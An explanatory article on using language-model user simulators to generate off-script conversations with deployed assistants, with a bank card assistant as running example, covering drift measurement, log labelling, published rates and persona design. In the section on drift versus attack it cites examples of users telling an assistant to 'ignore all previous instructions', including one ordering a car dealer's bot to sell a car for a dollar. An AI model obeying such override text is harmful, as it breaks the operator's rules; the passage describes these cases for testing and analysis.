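# Simulated users for generating off-script conversations with deployed assistants

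## What a simulated user is and what going off-script means

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use one to test how an assistant behaves over a whole conversation before release, and to generate training conversations. In most such tests, the simulated user wants exactly what the assistant is meant to provide. Real users may want other things, and a simulator can also play someone who turns to something outside the assistant's purpose partway through a conversation. To judge how well it plays that part, we first need to define the assistant's purpose and who decides it.

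### A bank's card assistant

A bank might put an assistant in its mobile app to help customers track, receive and activate their cards. The bank is the operator, the business that deploys an assistant for a purpose. It pays an AI company for access to a language model and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant reads before the customer's first message. The bank's system prompt covers checking a customer's identity, looking up a delivery, explaining activation and ordering a replacement, but not loans, bereavement or homework. The user is whoever types into the chat window.

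This vocabulary follows Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), uses "developer" where Anthropic uses "operator". Both companies warn that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions, and OpenAI adds that users' goals may not match the developer's. This explains much off-script behaviour without assuming any mischief by the user. For example, a customer who sees a chat box under the bank's logo has little reason to suspect that it handles only cards.

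### The simulation loop

A simulated conversation starts with two pieces of text, a goal and a persona. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) defines the goal as what the user wants and the persona as how the user acts. In that paper, the persona includes whether the user gives all the information at once or waits for questions, and which of the assistant's failings make the user change behaviour. For the card assistant, the goal might be to find out why a card ordered eleven days ago has not come. The persona might be a 58-year-old woman who has just moved house, writes short unpunctuated messages and gets cross when she has to repeat herself.

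The simulator uses these to write an opening message. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, prompts the simulator to give just enough context for the assistant to begin, so the customer opens with "my card still hasnt come" and leaves the house move for later. The assistant reads that message after its system prompt, perhaps looks up the delivery, and answers. The simulator then reads the answer and writes the next message.

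OpenAI notes that its models learn to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant, so a general model needs some help to play the user. *Ask Now, Use Later* swaps the labels on the transcript, so that the assistant's messages reach the simulator marked as a user's and the simulator's own earlier messages come back marked as an assistant's. The simulator therefore writes the user's messages as replies in the assistant role.

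Something has to end the exchange. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, write the whole conversation as

τ = (c, u₁, a₁, …, uₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, uₙ)

where c is the user's intent, each u is a user message and each a is an assistant message. The intent describes what the user is after without laying down what happens at each turn. The conversation stops when the simulator emits a special end marker or when it reaches a maximum number of user turns, which the researchers set at five while training their own simulator.

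*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the simulator's task at each step of the loop as modelling P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), the probability of each possible next message uₜ given the conversation so far, Cₜ₋₁, and the speaker's context, Ψ. That context can include demographics, knowledge and personal circumstances. If the goal is written separately as c, the formula becomes P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ, c). Because this is a distribution, the same woman with the same late card can take the conversation in different directions on different runs.

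A fixed list of user messages also can't replace a simulated user, because each user message depends on Cₜ₋₁, the conversation so far. Suppose a tester saves three messages from an old conversation: a question about the card, a date of birth, and "ok send me a new one then". They make sense as long as the assistant asks for a date of birth and then reports the card lost. If next month's version asks for a postcode first, the saved reply still gives a date of birth. If it says the card will arrive tomorrow, the last message still asks for a replacement. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service assistants, replaced conversations collected in advance with a language model working from a written scenario. A fixed list is even less suitable for off-script conversations, because the assistant's reply may be what prompts the user to go off-script. For example, if the assistant ends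 a card enquiry with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", a customer who has been thinking about a car might ask for a loan.

### What counts as off-script

An off-script turn is a user message that asks for or raises something the operator's instructions do not provide for. Drift is the movement, over a conversation, from the deployment's purpose to such turns. Suppose the card customer has just learned that her card will arrive on Thursday. She might go on in any of these ways:

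- "while im here can I borrow about 4000 for a car" asks for another of the bank's services. The bank does lend money. It just did not set up this assistant to handle lending.
- "my husband always did the bank stuff, he died in january" is a personal disclosure, and contains no request at all. A definition that counted only requests would miss it.
- "can you explain fractions, its for my grandson" has nothing to do with the bank.
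- "actually dont post it ill pick it up at the branch" is a change of mind within the assistant's purpose, and it is not off-script.

The last sort is easy to miscount as off-script because the user has plainly changed direction. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a real case, in Azerbaijani, of a user who asked an agent for an Android music app and later wanted an app for free calls instead. The change is large, but both requests are on script if the operator set the agent up to build apps.

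Whether a message is off-script depends on the system prompt as much as on the message itself. If the bank adds a line to the prompt telling the assistant to send loan enquiries to the lending page, the same loan question is no longer off-script. If the line only tells the assistant to stick to cards, the question is still off-script, because lending remains outside what the bank set the assistant up to do.

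Calling a message off-script also doesn't determine what a good answer is. When a user raises something the system prompt neither covers nor excludes, Anthropic wants its model to be helpful by default and to judge what falls within the spirit of the operator's instructions. For example, a support assistant for a software product can typically help with a general coding question. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose user asks for the latest sports news, where the assistant should decline and offer cooking advice. The two examples are broadly consistent, because coding is close to software support and sports news is unrelated to cooking. Anthropic also doesn't let operators turn off some behaviour, such as telling users what the assistant cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and giving basic safety information when a life is at risk. If the widow's next message hints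 that she does not want to go on living, the assistant should respond to that rather than return to Thursday's delivery, even though the bank's instructions don't mention the subject.

### Drift, attack and simulator error

Near the recipe example, OpenAI describes a user who orders a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and calls this user malicious. Unlike the woman who asks about a loan because she wants one, this attacker wants the assistant to break its rules. Developers test for attacks too, but results from a simulator that hunts for weaknesses provide little information about ordinary customers. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to separate ordinary users from attackers with a judging model, which passes a simulated user as natural only if it sounds like a plausible traveller or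 customer, "not an API auditor, benchmark adversary, or prompt optimiser".

Wording alone will not always distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user who goes off-script. In another of OpenAI's examples, a ninth-grade algebra student tells a tutoring assistant to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. Attackers often use the same phrase, but the student wants to get out of doing homework.

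A simulator error is a turn in which the simulator departs from its own instructions, for example by inventing an order number. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) records a bad case in which a simulator that was supposed to play a retail customer with a task to complete instead said it would act as if it sat at a Linux terminal. When the shop's agent declined and asked for identification, the simulator requested a biography of a young figure skater. Anyone reading only the transcript would take both messages for unrelated requests from a user. Identifying them as errors requires checking the simulator's instructions.

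Testers sometimes ask for off-script turns. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tells the model that the simulated person is a "chatter-box" who keeps bringing up topics unrelated to the goal, so the simulator is following its instructions when it changes the subject. By contrast, the prompt in *SkillEvo* (2026) forbids its simulated cloud-computing customer to start anything beyond the agent's capability, so if that simulator makes such a request, it must be a mistake.

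A simulator's errors can be entirely plausible. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a simulator replayed the Azerbaijani session and followed the real user's switch from the music app to the calling app. When the agent then said it could not deliver a working app, the simulator dropped both ideas and asked for a calculator, whereas the real user had only answered "ok". Plenty of people might have asked for the calculator, but a tester who counts such turns as drift is partly measuring the simulator's habits.

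The literature makes this distinction harder by using "drift" both for users going off-script and for simulator errors. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) uses "goal drift" for the error of a simulator leaving its prescribed sequence of steps. For example, a booking fails for Wednesday and the simulator skips to Friday, although its instructions say to try Thursday next. Ni and colleagues likewise describe simulated personas drifting in style, beliefs or goals over long conversations, which is also a simulator error. Using "drift" only for users avoids confusing the behavior under study with a fault in the simulator.

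Mixing them up also leads to unfair judgments of the assistant. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator that leaves out part of its task can make the assistant appear to fail. In one conversation in *CUEing User Simulators*, the simulator approved a change to an order and sent its stop signal in the same message, so the assistant never got a turn to make the change.

### From agendas to language models

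Simulated users predate today's chatbots. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces them to statistical models of user behaviour by Eckert and colleagues in 1997 and by Pietquin and Dutoit in 2006, and to the hand-written rules of Schatzmann and colleagues in 2007. Schatzmann's design, the agenda-based simulator, became a standard one. As *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) explains, the simulated user keeps a stack of things to do, called the agenda, and the main task is updating it after each turn as more information comes out. A card customer's agenda might have "ask where the card is" on top and "ask for a replacement" beneath. Other researchers learned the user's behaviour from recorded conversations, at first with statistics and later with neural networks, which needed enough training data and were harder to interpret, according to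 *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025). Early simulators were also very limited in what they could say. An agenda-based customer could ask about a loan only if somebody had written loans into the rules, and *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) mentions some simulators that produced only yes-or-no preferences.

Large language models removed that limit. A developer could now describe a customer in a paragraph and get fluent messages on any subject, and prompted simulators, which are general assistant models told to act as users, became the most common kind. Researchers then began to fine-tune models on real users' messages to write as users do. *Know You First and Be You Better* names PlatoLM and Parrot as early examples of these trained user models. A language model that can bring up a loan unprompted can also bring up something irrelevant,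 such as a Linux terminal, and agendas have come back as a means of control. *ARGUS* (2026) proposes an agenda-driven framework for reliable simulation, and *SkillEvo* makes its simulator report at each turn which topics it has raised, so that a separate program can track what remains.

### Testing and training assistants

Simulated users are most often used for testing, and *τ-bench* is a typical example. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The simulated customer gets written instructions. The agent has to collect information from the customer, use tools that act on a database and obey the company's policies. It passes if the database ends in the one correct state and a text-matching program finds the required information in its messages. Later benchmarks change what the user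 does. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), users in UserBench reveal their preferences gradually, and τ²-bench lets both the user and the agent act on the shared environment, as a card customer would by pressing "activate" while the assistant talks her through it.

Checking the final database state is better suited to testing whether the assistant sent a card than to testing how it handles drift. The card arrives on Thursday and the database looks the same whether the assistant answers the widow kindly or ignores her. To test off-script handling, a person or a model has to judge the conversation itself. Developers often use a language model for this too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators as serving two roles, writing the user's turns and rating how the agent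 did.

The other use is training. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* describes two forms. Developers generate synthetic conversations because collecting real ones by hand is slow and expensive, and they use simulated users for reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries out responses and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. An unrealistic user does more damage in training than in a test because the assistant adapts to it. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers may optimise agents in the wrong direction when simulated users behave differently from people. For example, a card assistant trained only with customers who talk about cards gets no practice with the loan, the fractions or the widow.

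## How often real users go off-script, and what the logs can show

A bank that wants its simulated customers to go off-script as often as real ones first has to find out how often real customers do. The evidence is in the production log, the record of real customers' conversations with the deployed assistant. Besides the overall rate, the bank needs to know what customers turned to, at which message, what the assistant had just said, and whether they returned to the subject of their cards.

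### Drawing and labelling the sample

The tester draws whole conversations at random, because a single message doesn't show whether the user changed the subject. The sampling period has to be long enough to cover both ordinary and unusual days. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024), people using a chatbot about eye surgery asked 38% of their logistical questions on the day before the operation. Heavy users can also dominate a sample. In *ASHABot* (2024), one of about twenty Indian community health workers sent 555 of the 1,761 messages. Taking only one conversation per customer prevents this, but the result then gives equal weight to each customer rather than each conversation.

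A labeller then reads the system prompt that was in force on the day of the conversation and marks each user turn as on-script or off-script. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive versions of a card-delivery assistant at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The fourth gained tools for looking up and changing the delivery address, so a customer's request to change her address may have been off-script under the earlier versions but on-script under the fourth.

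System prompts rarely settle every case. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of whether models keep to an operator's purpose, gives each test assistant a primary role, a list of allowed behaviours and a list of forbidden ones. A tester can rewrite a real system prompt in this form and add a ruling whenever a message fits neither list. Most rulings will concern subjects close to the ones the assistant handles. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) note in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* that out-of-scope messages are particularly hard to tag when their meaning overlaps with one of those subjects. For example, "can you put my card limit up" is harder to label than the grandson's fractions.

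Social messages need their own label. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of a cybersecurity tutor, counts 1,361 social messages such as "ok" and "you are useless", 663 barely relevant or uninterpretable messages, and 392 questions about the course or platform, such as how to get an extension. If a tester called all of these off-script, social messages would make up more than half of the count. Questions split across several messages are a smaller problem. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) merges them before labelling, which reduced 354 interactions to 304.

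Counting the assistant's refusals is a poor way to measure how often users go off-script, because assistants also fail to answer questions they are meant to answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the UK government's chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions, so a count of unanswered questions would include about one in eight of the in-scope ones. Existing routing labels also don't reliably show which messages are off-script. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a question router that sorts messages into types such as greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions. These types are used to choose how to reply, and a request for advice may be about something within the chatbot's subject.

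Two people should label part of the sample independently. Raw agreement between them is misleading when drift is rare. If each marks 6% of conversations as drifting, entirely at random, they will still agree on 88.7% of them (0.94² + 0.06²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With 95% observed agreement, kappa in this example is only 0.56. Good agreement is possible, though. Three authors of *Different but Equal* (2018) sorted 769 messages to chatbots into ten types of intent and reached 0.84.

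A language model or a set of rules can label far more conversations than people can, but even a small error rate can badly distort the count of a rare kind. Suppose 5 conversations in 1,000 contain an unrelated request, and an automatic labeller finds all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will report about 15, about three times the true number. Errors can also make a count too low. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) uses rules to label 4,093 queries to a student support service, and the labels had a precision of 75% when checked by hand. The rules put some enquiries about the status of a request in other categories but put no other enquiries in that one, so the reported 20.4% for status enquiries is a minimum.

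### Recording the course of a drift

For each conversation with an off-script turn, the tester records where the drift started, what came just before it, how many turns it lasted and whether the user returned. Suppose the card customer asks about her card, gives her date of birth and learns that the card will arrive on Thursday. She then asks to borrow 4,000 for a car, and the assistant says it can't help with loans. She asks whether 2,000 would be easier, and then whether someone has to be in on Thursday. Her drift started at the third user turn, followed a completed answer, lasted two turns and ended with a return. If she had left after the second loan question, the tester would note that her card enquiry was already settled, to distinguish her from a customer who abandons an unfinished task.

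Conversations that start off-script also need to be treated separately. Someone who opens the card assistant and immediately asks for a loan has chosen the wrong assistant, and the conversation contains no shift from on-script to off-script for a simulator to reproduce.

Counts of where drift starts are easy to misread because fewer conversations reach the later turns. In 4,000 production conversations that Alcobaça and colleagues sampled, the median customer sent three messages. Of every 1,000 conversations, 757 reached a second user turn, 240 a sixth and 106 an eighth. If ten of those 1,000 start to drift at the second turn and ten at the eighth, the chance of starting to drift is about 1.3% at the second turn and 9.4% at the eighth. Dividing the number of drifts that start at each turn by the number of conversations that reached it, excluding those already off-script, corrects for this.

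The message just before a user goes off-script often helps to explain why. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot research, cites Silvervarg and Jönsson's 2013 observation that students sent off-topic messages when they did not know which topics the chatbot could discuss. *Revolutionizing Customer Interactions* (2023) summarises an analysis of 24,074 exchanges with a banking chatbot, in which users whose request failed repeated it, rephrased it or switched topic. Some drift is therefore a response to the assistant, and a version that fails less often or makes clearer what it can discuss should produce less of it. A drift rate measured on last year's version may be wrong for this year's, even if the customers are the same.

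### What a thousand conversations can establish

Suppose the bank labels a random sample of 1,000 conversations that open with a question about a card. The numbers below are invented, and each drifting conversation is counted under only one kind of drift.

| What the customer does | Conversations | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in scope | 940 | 94.0% | 92.4% to 95.3% |
| Asks for another bank service | 40 | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
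| Discloses something personal | 15 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| Makes an unrelated request | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| All drift | 60 | 6.0% | 4.7% to 7.6% |

The interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. Wilson's formula, for an observed share p in n conversations, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For all drift, p is 0.06 and n is 1,000, which gives (0.0619 ± 0.0148) / 1.0038, or 4.7% to 7.6%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. If only two customers had made unrelated requests, it would put the lower limit below zero.

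The estimate of the overall rate is fairly precise, but the rate of unrelated requests could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. For an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month, that is about 200 to 1,200 unrelated requests. A simulated set in which 1% of customers ask for something unrelated would have double the observed rate and still be consistent with this sample.

The sample may miss rare kinds of conversation. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a hint of suicide, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The bank should search the rest of the log for rare kinds by keyword or with a classifier, since a tester can learn little from five examples about how people make unrelated requests. It must keep the conversations it finds this way out of the table, because they did not come from the random sample. The interval will also be too narrow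 if a few customers supply many of the conversations, because it is calculated as if conversations were independent.

### Published rates

Most published log studies give a single figure for how often users go off-script, without a full record of how drift starts and ends. Teaching is the best covered field. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024), *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) and the course-aware tutor study all label what students sent to a course assistant. In health, *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) reports on Mo, an assistant in the medical advice chat of the health insurer Alan, and ASHABot answers health workers' questions. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (Kucia, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) analyses an assistant that answered spoken questions at an art exhibition in Warsaw. The percentages for ASHABot, StudyChat and the course-aware tutor are calculated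 from their published counts.

| Study | Published | Size | Share outside the purpose | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues | 2025 | 727 questions over a month | 80.5% | Questions a language model judged not relevant to the exhibition |
| *Conversational Medical AI* | 2024 | 1,566 conversations | 41% | Insurance, administration or signs of mental distress, as judged by Mo |
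| *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* | 2024 | A sample with a 5% margin of error | 26% | Other assignments and non-programming topics, as judged by one author |
| *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* | 2026 | 304 interactions | 7.6% | Questions unrelated to the task or assignment |
| *ASHABot* | 2024 | 1,761 messages over 107 days | 4.1% | Small talk |
| *The StudyChat Dataset* | 2025 | 16,846 labelled messages | 1.5% | Chit-chat, greetings, thanks and other off-topic messages |

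Neither the average of these figures nor the middle one should be taken as typical, because much of the spread comes from what each study counts as off-script. Greetings and thanks make up 119 of StudyChat's 250 off-topic messages, and without them the share drops to 0.8%. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* counts a request for help with a different lab as out of scope because its tutor was set up for one project. The same request would be on script with a tutor for the whole course. ASHABot's classifier is more inclusive, putting 91.5% of messages under clinical queries, including many on topics beyond pregnancy and childcare. A stricter reading of the bot's purpose might count some of those as off-script.

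Mo's 41% is the figure most likely to mislead a bank. It includes people who needed the same company's insurance service, much like a bank's card customer who wants a loan. But it also includes signs of mental distress, which may not count as off-script because Alan's protocols already require a human to step in. The figure also doesn't separate people who arrived with an insurance question from those who raised one later in the conversation.

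The drift rate also depends on whether we count conversations, messages or users. Suppose the invented bank customers send four messages each, and every drifting customer sends one off-script message. The drift rate is then 6% of conversations but only 1.5% of messages. *The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System*, an early study of a chatbot advertised for learning foreign languages, counts how many users mentioned each topic at least once. Only 22.69% of users ever talked about study, and many preferred to treat the chatbot as a friend and tell it about private emotional problems.

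Setting and interface explain more of the spread. The Warsaw visitors spoke into a microphone hanging in the middle of a public room, after one of four trigger phrases, and nearly a third of their questions were incomplete or cut off. The system also treated each question separately, so the 80.5% can't measure how users' questions changed over a conversation. At the other end, ASHABot's users sent 1,040 of their messages by tapping questions that the bot suggested. All 72 small-talk messages probably came from the other 721, which would make small talk 10% of the messages that users typed or recorded. Adding suggested questions can therefore lower the measured rate without changing what users want.

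Less has been published on government, banking and shopping assistants. The Government Digital Service ran two pilots in which users asked 23,838 and 2,670 questions, but it does not report what share fell outside government guidance. It does mention one relevant kind of question, from people who wanted an adviser with access to their personal information. It also counts 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply, about 1.9% of the questions if each attempt was one question, but these attacks belong in a separate count. Alcobaça and colleagues compare Nubank's card conversations with 226 off-topic conversations from production traffic, but they chose these as a contrast and give no rate either. *MMShopBench* (2026) uses a balanced sample of 400 conversations from two shopping intents in a deployed assistant's logs, so readers cannot work out the off-topic share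 from it.

Personal disclosures are the hardest kind of off-script message to quantify. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) reports occasional messages about loneliness and racism to a university course assistant, including one from a student who wrote "I'm just lonely", but "occasional" is too vague to set a rate from. None of the published figures can replace the bank's own labelled sample, but they suggest which kinds of message to look for and give an operator reason not to assume the rate is negligible before measuring it.

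### Why public chat collections are weak references

A developer without production logs can use WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of about a million real conversations each, to see how people phrase requests, make typing mistakes and change their minds. But both record general-purpose chat, where users may ask for almost anything. Someone who plans a trip and then asks for a poem has changed topic without going off-script, because no operator had set a purpose for the conversation. Raising personal matters is also normal in general-purpose chat. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, 18% of users who wrote their own questions in their first session sought personal advice.

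Conversations that begin with travel can't stand in for a travel company's logs either, because the users knew they were using a general chatbot. They had no reason to hold back an unrelated question, wonder what the assistant could do, or mistake it for a way to reach a company's staff. They may therefore have changed topics more or less often than a travel company's users would.

RealSim, a benchmark that compares simulated with real conversations, inherits this weakness and also removes some of the users' topic changes. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept those in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task or topic, and occasionally cropped irrelevant turns. In their example, a user plans a trip to New York for four turns and then switches to an unrelated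 topic, and only the four turns about the trip remain.

Keeping only task-focused conversations makes sense for comparing how real and simulated users carry out the same task, but it removes drift from the reference data. A simulator compared with such data will look less realistic if it changes the subject as often as real people do, and will lose nothing if it never does. Liu and colleagues encourage practitioners to substitute conversations from their own deployments, but they ask for task-focused ones, so a bank that follows this advice could also remove its own customers' drift.

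### Who and what is missing from the logs

Even a well-labelled production log covers only the people who used the assistant and the messages that the operator kept. Some people leave before they write anything. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) examines 10,535 conversations with a Nepali health chatbot. Of these, 1,785 ended after the user had filled in a form about age and other personal details, so the log can't show what those users would have asked. Others leave partway through, and a customer who gives up and phones the bank looks the same in the log as one who got an answer and left satisfied. Researchers often remove more data when they clean the log. The Nepali study excluded trivial messages such as "thank you", among others, which reduced 27,689 queries to 14,132. That is sensible for judging medical answers, but a tester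 measuring drift should start from the uncleaned log.

A low drift rate may partly reflect requests that users keep to themselves because they have learned what the assistant refuses. In *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course*, a student asked the tutor for help with lab 4, and it answered that it could only help with another project and referred the student to the instructor. The student may well not ask again, despite still needing the help. Operators can also tell users about an assistant's limits in advance. New users of GOV.UK Chat now see three messages, one of which sets out its purpose and scope, according to its lead product manager. The drift rate could therefore rise if a new version refuses fewer requests. Comparing each user's first conversation with later ones gives some idea of the effect, but only for users who came back, and the others may have stayed away because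 of a refusal.

Privacy filters remove messages more directly. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of how the chatbot works, explains that software checks each question for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question without storing it and tells the user. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot also warns people not to share personal information, which should discourage disclosures that the pattern check would miss. MMShopBench's quality control removes conversations with identifying or otherwise sensitive content.

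A filter like this at the bank would probably let through the widow's message about her husband but reject it if she added a callback number. The 15 personal disclosures in the invented table would then be an undercount, and a simulator built to match them would produce too few. The bank can reduce this problem without keeping the text by having the filter record each rejection, including the turn and the pattern it matched. The tester then at least knows how many user turns are missing and can report the drift rate as a range.

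## Choosing personas and goals

The bank can see from a labelled log which topics its customers turn to and how often. To simulate those customers, it still has to decide what each one wants (the goal) and who they are and how they ask (the persona).

### Why a persona can't replace a goal

Suppose two simulated users of a bank's assistant each want to find out where their card is and then borrow 4,000 for a car. A hurried 58-year-old might write "wheres my card" and later "can I borrow 4000", while a polite student might take three sentences over each request. Both go off-script when they ask for the loan. If the tester keeps the personas but removes the loan from the goal, probably neither will. Adding more personas who only want their cards will just produce more conversations about cards.

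*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) varies the simulated user's persona but not the goal. It adds instructions about manner to the simulator's usual prompt, so one shopper answers a single question at a time and another argues with the agent, while the task and the facts each shopper knows stay the same. This is a good way to test how an agent handles different customers, but ten such personas with the same card enquiry would give the bank no off-script conversations to study.

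Prompted simulators also seldom add goals beyond those they are given. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counts how often simulated users made demands beyond their assigned intent. GPT-4o did so in 0.5% of cases on maths tasks and 1.1% on coding tasks, and GPT-4o mini did so in about 10% on both. UserLM-8b, a model trained to simulate users, did so in 40% on maths and 46% on coding. These extra demands still came up within maths and coding tasks, whereas asking for a loan during a card enquiry is a bigger departure. A tester who wants a prompted simulator to ask for loans should therefore write that into its goal.

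The goal also needs to specify when the second request comes up. If the bank's goal just lists a card and a loan, the simulator may ask for both at once, and the conversation won't drift. *MUSE* (2026), a method for building user profiles from Chinese conversations, gives the example of a lawyer who wanted scripts for promotional videos and mentioned only later that he had helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. The first version of his profile listed the case as background, so a simulator would probably have mentioned it in its opening message. The final version marks the case as hidden context.

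### Where goals come from

The system prompt is the easiest source of goals. A prompt about card delivery supplies on-script goals, such as tracking, activating or replacing a card. It supplies off-script goals only where the operator has named something for the assistant to avoid. A tester can find a few more by considering requests closely related to each permitted task, such as raising a card's limit, but the prompt won't lead them to unrelated goals, such as getting help with a grandson's fractions.

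Another option is to ask a language model what else customers might say. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, note that one prompt yields one answer unless the model samples at random, and that random sampling alone usually adds little variety. They get more variety by putting a different persona into each prompt. A model asked for a question that a moving-company driver would put to an assistant produces one about getting a grand piano down from a third-floor flat. For a chemical kinetics researcher, it produces one about the decomposition of hydrogen peroxide. These goals are varied, but each follows from the person's job. A chemist whose card is late is more likely to want the card, or perhaps a loan. The model's suggestions also don't include how often customers have each goal.

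A tester who works from a list of categories can guarantee that every listed kind of request appears. Ge and colleagues consider a complete list impractical except in a narrow field such as mathematics. Card delivery is also a narrow field, but a list of off-script goals has to cover everything outside that field. A single category such as "unrelated request" could include questions about fractions, a recipe or a parking fine.

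Of these sources, only logs show how often real customers make each request and what prompted it. But it is hard to get beyond the requests they contain, a limitation Ge and colleagues describe for seed examples in general. The five unrelated requests in the invented log of 1,000 conversations give the tester at most five subjects. Logs also lack requests that customers held back and any that a new product will prompt.

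Turning a log into goals can also lose the drift. Liu and colleagues summarise the main task of each real conversation, such as creating a résumé for an accounts assistant position. *TRACER* (2026), which builds simulated customers from business data, extracts the user's main goal at the start of the conversation. Either method would reduce the car buyer's conversation to "find out where the card is". The bank should instead extract every goal in the conversation, along with what came just before each one.

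The sources work best together. The log supplies the categories and their rates, a list adds categories that the bank knows about but did not sample, and a model varies the subject within each category, so that unrelated requests are not all about fractions.

### Where personas come from

The simplest persona is "a human user", the generic persona in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It leaves everything about the customer to the model's default behaviour. In the maths tutoring conversations collected for *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), real users averaged 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o averaged 89.5 when it played the user with no profile and reasoned before each message.

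Large synthetic collections offer variety instead. The best known is PersonaHub, which Ge and colleagues built from web pages. They showed a model a text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on injections for children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse. This method misses people with little presence on the web, such as children, beggars and film crew. To include them, Ge and colleagues also asked the model who was close to each persona, which led from the nurse to a child with a chronic illness, and repeated this for six rounds. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, usually one or two sentences long.

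PersonaHub's billion personas are far more than the bank needs, and they are not a sample of its customers. How often a kind of person appears in the collection depends on web text and on the model's associations. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that such collections have no field for what the person wants, so the bank would still have to supply the goals. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records and reports 400 controlled trials in which simulated users showed or correctly held back an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. That is good evidence that a simulator can follow a persona, but it doesn't show that the bank has such customers.

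Other collections start from data about real populations. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws age, occupation, income and other attributes from census data and has a model write the rest of the description. *Synthia* (2025) builds life stories from the posts of real Bluesky users, and reports that a model tended to write very short stories or invent material for anyone with fewer than 100 posts in two years. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that population datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people, and that producing reliable personas for a target population remains unsolved. Even a perfect sample of a country's population would differ from the group of people who use a bank's card chat.

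A tester can also have a model write personas to fit the scenario. Liu and colleagues gave a model each task and asked for a suitable person, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" for a conversation about managing diabetes. This avoids the mismatches that occur when goals and personas are drawn separately, such as a childless 20-year-old asking how to help a grandson with fractions. But the model's personas may not match the people who actually have the problem, and it may produce the most obvious person every time.

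Profiles extracted from real users avoid that guess. *CUEing User Simulators* describes RealUserSim, which builds profiles of people who have several WildChat sessions. Each profile contains the person's demographics, instructions for behaving as they do, and examples of their messages. The bank could do the same with its own log and store each customer's goals with their profile. But nearly all of the bank's customers leave less text than that. The median is three short messages, which is too little to learn much about a person. A persona built from so few messages should describe how the customer writes and leave most of the biography blank.

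### SimulatorArena and RealSim

SimulatorArena provides the best evidence that detailed profiles help. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes. Afterwards, each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then extracted a profile of the user from each conversation. The profile has two main parts:

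- What the user knows or wants. In tutoring, this is a grade for each concept in the problem, from "knows well" to "not introduced". In document writing, it is a set of preferences such as tone or how to sign off an email.
- How the user communicates. This covers writing style, such as grammar and sentence fragments, and interaction style, such as message length, asking for clarification and giving feedback. There are 29 such attributes for tutoring and 28 for documents.

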